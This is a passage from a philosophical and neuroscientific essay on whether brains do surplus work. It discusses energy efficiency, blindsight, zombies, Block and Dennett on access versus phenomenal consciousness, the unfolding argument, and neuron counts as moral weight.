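Brains do seem to economise on energy. According to *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, a mammal's brain uses more than half of its energy to produce spikes, and the average human neuron probably fires only about once per second. About 99.9% of neurons are therefore not firing in any given millisecond. V1 neurons also became less precise in the underfed mice, which suggests that brains can save energy when food is short.

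Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo make a much bolder claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026). They model the brain as a compact sphere of neurons and use Landauer's principle to calculate the least power it could run on, 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, calls the research pioneering and contrasts the brain's total consumption of 20 watts with the enormous energy demands of artificial intelligence.

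Even if the brain were this close to a physical limit, it could still be doing unnecessary work, because the limit depends on how much information the brain processes in the model. A minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, which gives 10¹² bits per second for 10¹¹ neurons. Ma and Guo get a number nearly a billion times larger because they count the detailed changes in the neurons' voltage as information. The brain could produce those changes efficiently without needing them.

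A small surplus may also be hard for selection to remove. If 1% of the brain were unnecessary, it would use about 0.2 watts, or 4 kilocalories per day, about the energy in a quarter of a sugar cube. That could matter over thousands of generations, but only if a mutation removed the useless neurons and left the rest alone. Zheng and Meister note that changing one gene can alter connections at thousands of places, because the brain has many copies of each type of neuron. A change that removed useless neurons in one place might therefore remove useful ones elsewhere.

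The energy argument is also weaker against surplus processing than against surplus neurons. Cook notes that looking at things or solving problems raises the brain's energy use only marginally, and cites evidence that in primates the brain's energy use depends roughly on the number of neurons. This is compatible with spikes using a lot of energy, because neurons also fire when a person is doing nothing in particular. An animal that has to keep a circuit running anyway may save very little energy by stopping it from processing something the animal doesn't need.

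## Philosophical arguments about consciousness and surplus work

The brain's energy use can't settle whether conscious experience is surplus, because nobody knows whether an experience takes any energy beyond what the accompanying processing uses. Some philosophers suspect that experience has no function. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that it "seems to be among the chronically unemployed", since as far as anybody knows people could do everything they do without it.

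Blindsight looks like evidence for Fodor's suspicion. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people with V1 damage can tell stimuli in the blind field apart.
2. They have no conscious experience of those stimuli.
3. So people can make some visual discriminations without conscious experience.
4. If they can make some discriminations without it, they could make all of them without it, and the same goes for every other kind of behaviour.
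5. So behaviour does not require conscious experience.

Phillips and others reject step 2, which may well be false for some patients. Even if it is true of all patients, the conclusion also depends on step 4, which blindsight does little to support.

### From some behaviour to all behaviour

The discriminations that survive in blindsight are a small sample of what people do with their eyes, and they don't show that people could do the rest without conscious vision. Each of GY's judgements of the bars conveyed about a fifth of a bit of information, and he made them because an experimenter asked him to choose between two answers. He could not tell whose face he was looking at, and DB could not allow for the colour of the lighting. Step 4, as a claim about human brains, goes against most of what researchers know about these patients.

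Losing V1 removes most of the visual signal as well as visual experience, and the weak signal alone might explain why people with blindsight fail to recognise faces. Blindsight is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that recognising a face requires experience.

A few other examples of unconscious behaviour also support step 3. *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?* (Waldhorn, 2019) describes an experiment in which a brand of iced tea was flashed up too briefly for people to see it. Thirsty people then tended to choose that brand, but people who weren't thirsty were unaffected. It also describes a sleepwalker who drove a car, took a tyre iron from it and beat his mother-in-law. But Waldhorn warns that several well-known experiments like the iced-tea one have failed to replicate, and that an ability that *can* operate unconsciously may usually operate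 consciously. The psychologist Roy Baumeister compares such findings to showing that a thief can start a car without its keys, which doesn't make the keys useless.

### Conscious inessentialism

Step 4 is more plausible as a claim about what some possible creature could do. In 1991 the philosopher Owen Flanagan called this view conscious inessentialism. Flanagan and Polger define it in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* as the claim that any intelligent activity people do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. The view is independent of blindsight and rests mainly on the thought that any description of how a brain turns inputs into behaviour seems to leave open whether the process involves any experience.

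Philosophers call an imaginary creature that behaves like a person but experiences nothing a zombie. *Conversations with Zombies* (Moody, 1994) argues that on a planet of zombies, the inhabitants' talk would reveal that they weren't conscious. Zombies who grew up among people could pick up human talk about dreams and sensations, but zombies on their own would never have invented it. Human debates about whether two people see the same red would baffle them. Moody concludes that conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, is false at the level of a culture.

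Flanagan and Polger reply that zombies might well invent such words. They would notice that some of them bump into trees, and might call it "seeing" when a zombie's light sensors point the right way. If their speech centres stayed active while they recharged at night, they might report the results in the morning as "dreams". This is a good answer to the claim that zombies *could not* have our vocabulary, but Flanagan and Polger accept that zombies would be extremely unlikely to develop it. If so, experience probably affects human behaviour at least by giving people something to talk about.

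Even if zombies are possible, human experience may still have effects. A motorboat can follow the same course as a sailing boat, but the sail still moves the sailing boat, which would drift without it. Polger argues in *Zombies explained* (2000) that the possibility of zombies does not entail epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. Flanagan and Polger likewise say that consciousness could be inessential to intelligent life in general and still be essential to the human kind. Conscious inessentialism is a claim about what any mechanism would need, so even if it is true, we can't infer from it what would happen to a person who lost all experience.

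### Super-blindsight

Real patients can usually guess only when someone offers them a few possible answers. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if a patient learned to prompt himself, this would amount to making him conscious of events in the blind field. On Dennett's view, the patient's sight there would then differ from ordinary sight only in how little he could tell about those events.

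Dennett then imagined a patient who could "guess" the words on a page in the blind field, and even their typeface and colour. He thought nobody should believe this patient's claim to be guessing without experiencing anything.

Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, draws a different conclusion from a similar case, which he calls super-blindsight. He distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to see red or feel pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the deliberate control of action. A person with super-blindsight spontaneously knows that there is an X in the blind field, much as some people just know what time it is. But the person reports that there is something it is like to see an X in the sighted field, and nothing it is like to know about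 one in the blind field. If this report is correct, the person has access consciousness of the X in the blind field without phenomenal consciousness of it.

Dennett objected that the two sides of this patient's vision differ in more than experience. On the sighted side, the patient can describe the X's size, colour and background, but on the blind side he knows only that it is an X and not an O. This difference in knowledge could explain why he describes the two sides so differently. In a fair comparison, he would know the same amount about both. If he could describe at a glance a smudge on one arm of an orange X on his blind side, it would be very odd for him to deny seeing it. If he knew only "X, not O" on both sides, it would be hard to understand what he meant by saying that only one side came with an experience.

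I think Dennett is right that the comparison needs equal detail, but this doesn't refute Block, who chose a modest case on purpose. Block wanted to show only that access and experience are different ideas, and he accepts that super-blindsight may not exist. He followed up several reports of trained patients who seemed to have it, and none held up. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, argues that "access" and "experience" could still turn out to be two names for one psychological phenomenon.

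The disagreement affects whether experience could be surplus. If Dennett is right, a patient who regained every visual ability would have regained experience too, so experience could not be an idle extra. If Block is right, experience is something beyond those abilities, and it may or may not do any work. Block suspects that it does, because real patients seem to lack both experience and access. He compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without water, but the hydraulic one would stop if someone drained it.

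P4, who learned to respond to vague sensations in his blind quadrant, is probably the closest match to Dennett's retrained patient. Because he had those sensations, he is not a case of access without experience. But he didn't call them vision, so it isn't clear that he had regained sight.

Block also looks for the opposite case, experience without access. In 1960 George Sperling flashed grids of letters, such as three rows of three, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they saw all or nearly all of the letters but could name only about half. If a tone straight afterwards indicated which row to report, they could usually name every letter in it, whichever row it was. Block thinks they experienced all the letters at once but could use only some of them, which would mean that experience contains more than a person can report at one time. But each letter was still available if the tone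 picked out its row, so none was useless. People may also have had only a vague impression of the rows they weren't asked to report.

### Whether awareness allows unprompted action

Several authors have used blindsight to argue that experience has a function. Marcel wrote that a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, and Flanagan wrote that such a patient would not approach a water fountain unless somebody insisted. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick concluded that information must normally be conscious to guide voluntary action. Flanagan can hold that experience has a function and still accept conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, because his claim about function is only about people.

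Block calls the usual version of this reasoning a fallacy. The patient lacks experience of the glass, but information about the glass also fails to reach the systems that control reasoning and deliberate action. This loss of access is enough to explain why the patient doesn't reach for the glass. The loss of experience might have caused the loss of access, or the other way round, or the injury might have caused both. Block doesn't object to people proposing that experience makes access possible, as long as they present it as a hypothesis that needs evidence.

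Block illustrates a further problem by imagining Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. They vaporise it, the pipes burst, and everyone leaves their office to see what the noise is. The Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices. Experiments that suddenly silence part of a brain can mislead in the same way, as they did with the finches' song.

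John Searle made a related argument from epilepsy. During some seizures, people carry on walking, driving or playing the piano, but mechanically and without adapting well to anything new. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. Block replies that nobody had shown they lacked experience. A man who threads his way through a crowd may see the people around him vividly. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's original descriptions mostly concern failures of planning and decision-making.

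Patients' behaviour supports a link between awareness and the unprompted use of visual information. Lamme, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, notes that unseen stimuli never lead patients to act spontaneously, even after extensive training, but adds that they do lead monkeys to. Humphrey also reports that TN commented unprompted on things he perceived, despite saying that he had no visual sensations. If TN's account is accurate, unprompted use doesn't always need visual experience.

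### Solving what the first sweep cannot

Lamme argues that the first pass of signals up through the visual areas, which he calls the feedforward sweep, does not produce experience by itself. Each stage of the sweep takes about 10 milliseconds, and within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an image reaching the eye, the signals have reached areas that prepare movements. Some neurons respond selectively to faces from their first spikes. In his account, experience arises only when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the areas begin to influence each other, which he calls recurrent processing.

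Some of his evidence comes from magnetic pulses. A pulse over V1 can stop people from seeing a picture if it arrives about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. Pulses over higher areas work best earlier. One would expect this order if V1 needs a signal that returns from those areas.

According to Lamme, recurrent processing is useful for problems that no single group of neurons can solve. A well-camouflaged animal may differ from the forest behind it only in its overall texture, so the brain has to compare many parts of the scene to find its outline. Recognising a particular face also takes longer than detecting a face. In monkeys, face-selective neurons begin to distinguish expressions about 50 milliseconds after their first response, and individuals from any angle only after about 200 milliseconds.

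GY fits this pattern quite well, since he could guess a face's expression but not its identity. But his injury removed both the main input to the visual cortex and the area that would receive the returning signals, so a weaker first sweep could explain his difficulty without any special role for recurrence. The two hemispherectomy patients also provide some evidence against a strict division. They responded faster when unseen dots formed a shape, so grouping a few dots may not require either V1 or awareness on that side. A better test would leave the first sweep intact and block only the returning signals, which is closer to what the magnetic pulses do.

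Lamme also thinks recurrent processing may be enough for experience even when people report none. In one experiment, volunteers watched for certain letters while squares occasionally appeared in the textured background. Half later said they had not noticed any squares, but recordings showed recurrent activity between these volunteers' visual areas when the squares appeared. Lamme suggests they may have seen the squares but forgotten them. If so, their brains produced an experience that made little difference to what they said, though it could have affected something nobody tested.

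### What sensation adds

Humphrey distinguishes perception, through which an animal learns about the world, from sensation, through which it learns what is happening to its own body and how it feels about that. He thinks animals can collect information from different senses, weigh it and make intelligent choices without rich, human-like sensations. He calls this cognitive consciousness and expects that it evolved long before phenomenal consciousness.

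Humphrey argues that sensations give an animal a sense of self. DB could guess correctly but did not feel that the ability was his. Humphrey thinks that a person who lost the experiential side of every sense would also lose the sense of being someone. On this theory, an animal with a sense of self has more reason to value its own life and can use its own feelings to imagine what others feel. Experience is therefore valuable in a complicated social life, even though an animal can find a peanut without it.

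The patients support only a small part of this. They disown their guesses about one region of the visual field, but they don't lose their sense of self. Humphrey could reply that their other sensations preserve it. That is reasonable, but it means blindsight cannot test the larger claim. TN is a harder case. Humphrey suggests that he is unusually aware because he has no normal sight left. If so, a lack of sensation isn't enough to make someone disown what they perceive, and the contrast with normal sight may matter more.

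Humphrey's old films of the monkey Helen also bear on the idea that experience makes flexible action possible. In one, she stopped at an obstacle, leaned left, then right, and then went left. Humphrey takes this as a sign that she was choosing between the two routes. If he is right, and she had no visual sensations, then a monkey can hesitate and choose without them. But nobody knows whether she had any, and the pause could also have come from two competing impulses to move.

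### The unfolding argument

Some theories, including Lamme's and integrated information theory, hold that the brain's wiring determines whether it is conscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Humphrey quotes, describes integrated information theory as a one-to-one mapping between an experience and the causal structure of whatever produces it. According to this theory, a network in which signals travel only forwards has no experience, whatever it can do.

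Adrien Doerig and colleagues challenged such theories in 2019 with what they called the unfolding argument. Suppose a unit keeps track of whether a light has flashed an odd or an even number of times. Let x be 1 if there is a flash in a given interval and 0 if there isn't. The unit's state s starts at 0 and follows the rule

s(t) = [s(t − 1) + x(t)] mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. If the inputs over four intervals are 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1. The last state is 1, so the number of flashes was odd. The unit is recurrent because its own last state is one of its inputs.

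Four units in a row can replace the single recurrent unit. Each handles one interval and passes its result to the next, and relays deliver each input at the right time. The row gives the same answer as the original unit for every possible sequence of four inputs, but no signal ever returns to a unit it has left. Engineers can unfold any recurrent network in this way if it runs for a limited time, but the unfolded network is larger. A network of 1,000 units that updates 100 times becomes one of 100,000 units.

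Doerig and colleagues apply this to a whole person. In principle, a feedforward system could match everything someone says and does for a given period, including every report of experience. A theory in which recurrence determines whether a system is conscious implies that the person is conscious and the copy isn't. But experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour, which are identical in the two systems. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are false if the copy is conscious and untestable if it isn't.

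One reply is that scientists can look inside the systems and see which one has feedback. But they would still need to know whether feedback matters for experience, and what they know about that comes from comparing brain activity with reports. Defenders of wiring-based theories answer that researchers can first test a theory on people, whose brains are alike and whose reports are reasonably trustworthy, and then extend it to stranger systems. Much of science works this way, but a problem remains if two theories fit all the human evidence equally well and disagree only about the unfolded copy.

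Others object that the argument rules out too much. A table listing a response to every possible history of inputs could also match a person's behaviour. If matching behaviour makes internal differences untestable, theories that depend on memory, attention or the sharing of information would be untestable too, not only those about feedback.

The two systems also stop matching when they are damaged. Destroying the single unit in the example ruins the whole count, whereas destroying the third of the four units leaves the first two working. The systems also differ in how they could learn. A defender of the argument can reply that these differences arise in other circumstances, and that an engineer could build a copy that matches in those too, using still more units.

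Lamme would reject the argument's reliance on reports. He wants researchers to give neural evidence the same standing as behaviour, because otherwise they have to decide in advance which behaviour counts as a sign of experience. For example, split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can't communicate normally, may say they saw nothing on the left but use their left hand to draw the object shown there. Whether researchers conclude that a patient saw the object depends on whether they trust what the patient says or what the patient draws. Lamme's proposal avoids that choice, but he needs an independent reason to treat recurrence as the important neural feature.

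The unfolding argument shows that a given behaviour doesn't logically require feedback, but not that a brain could do without it. A feedforward human brain would need vastly more neurons, so feedback may be what lets a skull-sized brain do so much. A blindsight patient is also unlike the unfolded copy, because the patient's behaviour and reports differ from those of a person with normal sight.

### Unconscious processing and moral status

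The same findings come up in debates about which animals deserve moral concern. Many people think an animal's welfare matters only if it has experiences, so we need to know which behaviour is good evidence of them. Muehlhauser (2017) investigated this for Open Philanthropy in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*. He discusses unconscious vision when considering whether consciousness requires a cortex. If people can use some visual information without experiencing it, an animal's ability to use similar information may not show that it has experiences.

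Waldhorn applies this reasoning to invertebrates, using a list of 53 features that might indicate experience. People can pull a hand away from something hot by reflex, and some comatose patients withdraw a limb from a pinch. A similar reflex in an insect is therefore weak evidence that it feels pain. Waldhorn found that reactions to harmful stimuli and simple forms of learning were the features most likely to occur unconsciously in people.

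Humphrey takes the inference much further. He compares Helen picking up peanuts with a bullfrog catching ants, since both rely on visual routes beneath the cortex. He assumes that Helen had no visual experience and concludes that the frog has none either. He doubts that any animals except mammals and birds have phenomenal consciousness. Muehlhauser, by contrast, thinks that fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects probably aren't, though he calls his probabilities very "made-up".

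Humphrey's comparison is weak even if he is right about Helen. Her midbrain had developed in an animal that relied heavily on V1 for vision, whereas a frog's midbrain handles most of its vision throughout its life. A structure that supports no experience in one brain might support some in another, where it does a different job. Blindsight weakens visually guided movement as evidence of experience, but it is not much evidence that frogs lack experience.

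### Whether more neurons mean more moral weight

Redundancy also matters for the proposal that an animal's interests should count in proportion to its number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion and a chicken about 220 million, so the same improvement in welfare would count about 390 times as much for a human as for a chicken. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, illustrates this with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each. The humans' total is 20. Shriver gives the chickens' weighted total as 12.82, but 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 is about 25.6, so the weighting favours the chickens in this example.

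Shriver's main argument against the proposal is that neurons can be added to a network without changing what it does. In Shriver's example, one direct connection in a small network is replaced with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but gives the same output for every input. It seems very implausible that its experiences, if it had any, would matter 62.5% more. Shriver concludes that what the neurons do matters far more than how many there are.

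Shriver considers the reply that real brains contain few such neurons, because evolution and development tend to remove them. If so, a higher count would usually mean more processing. The overlap between V1 neurons complicates this reply, because doubling their number may add much less than double the information even if none is completely redundant.

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published Shriver's report, gives further reasons in its summary for caution about relying on neuron counts. Bees have few neurons but can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with thicker cortex in a particular area, but others link more pain with smaller brain regions. Intelligence might make some suffering easier to bear, since a person can remember that a pain will soon end. Rethink Priorities still gives neuron counts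 a limited role in a combined score that also includes evidence of particular abilities.

A possible reply is that duplicated processing multiplies experience. For example, two robots might share a room, one that hates the dark and one that prefers it. The second runs on 1,000 identical computers, which vote on what it does so that an occasional error has no effect. It behaves like a single robot and doesn't report stronger feelings than the other. But if each computer produces an experience, there may be 1,000 experiences of discomfort whenever the light is on, so on this view switching it off would be kinder.

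Shriver's chain adds relays, whereas the robot has 1,000 complete copies of whatever produces its feelings, so someone could consistently believe that the copies matter and the relays don't. It is much less clear that brains resemble the robot. Two V1 neurons that carry overlapping information about an edge are not two complete systems for seeing it, and each may also carry information that the other lacks.

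Parts of a brain might also have experiences of their own. Shriver notes that some people would give this possibility weight even if it is improbable, because it could involve so many extra experiences. But equally speculative possibilities may support the opposite conclusion. The idea also conflicts with the usual practice of using people's reports to separate conscious from unconscious processing. If a part of GY's brain could see the bars while GY truthfully denied seeing them, his denial would show only that the part of him that talks had no such experience. Blindsight would then no longer be evidence that any visual processing happens without experience, and the argument that began with Fodor's suspicion would fail at its second step.
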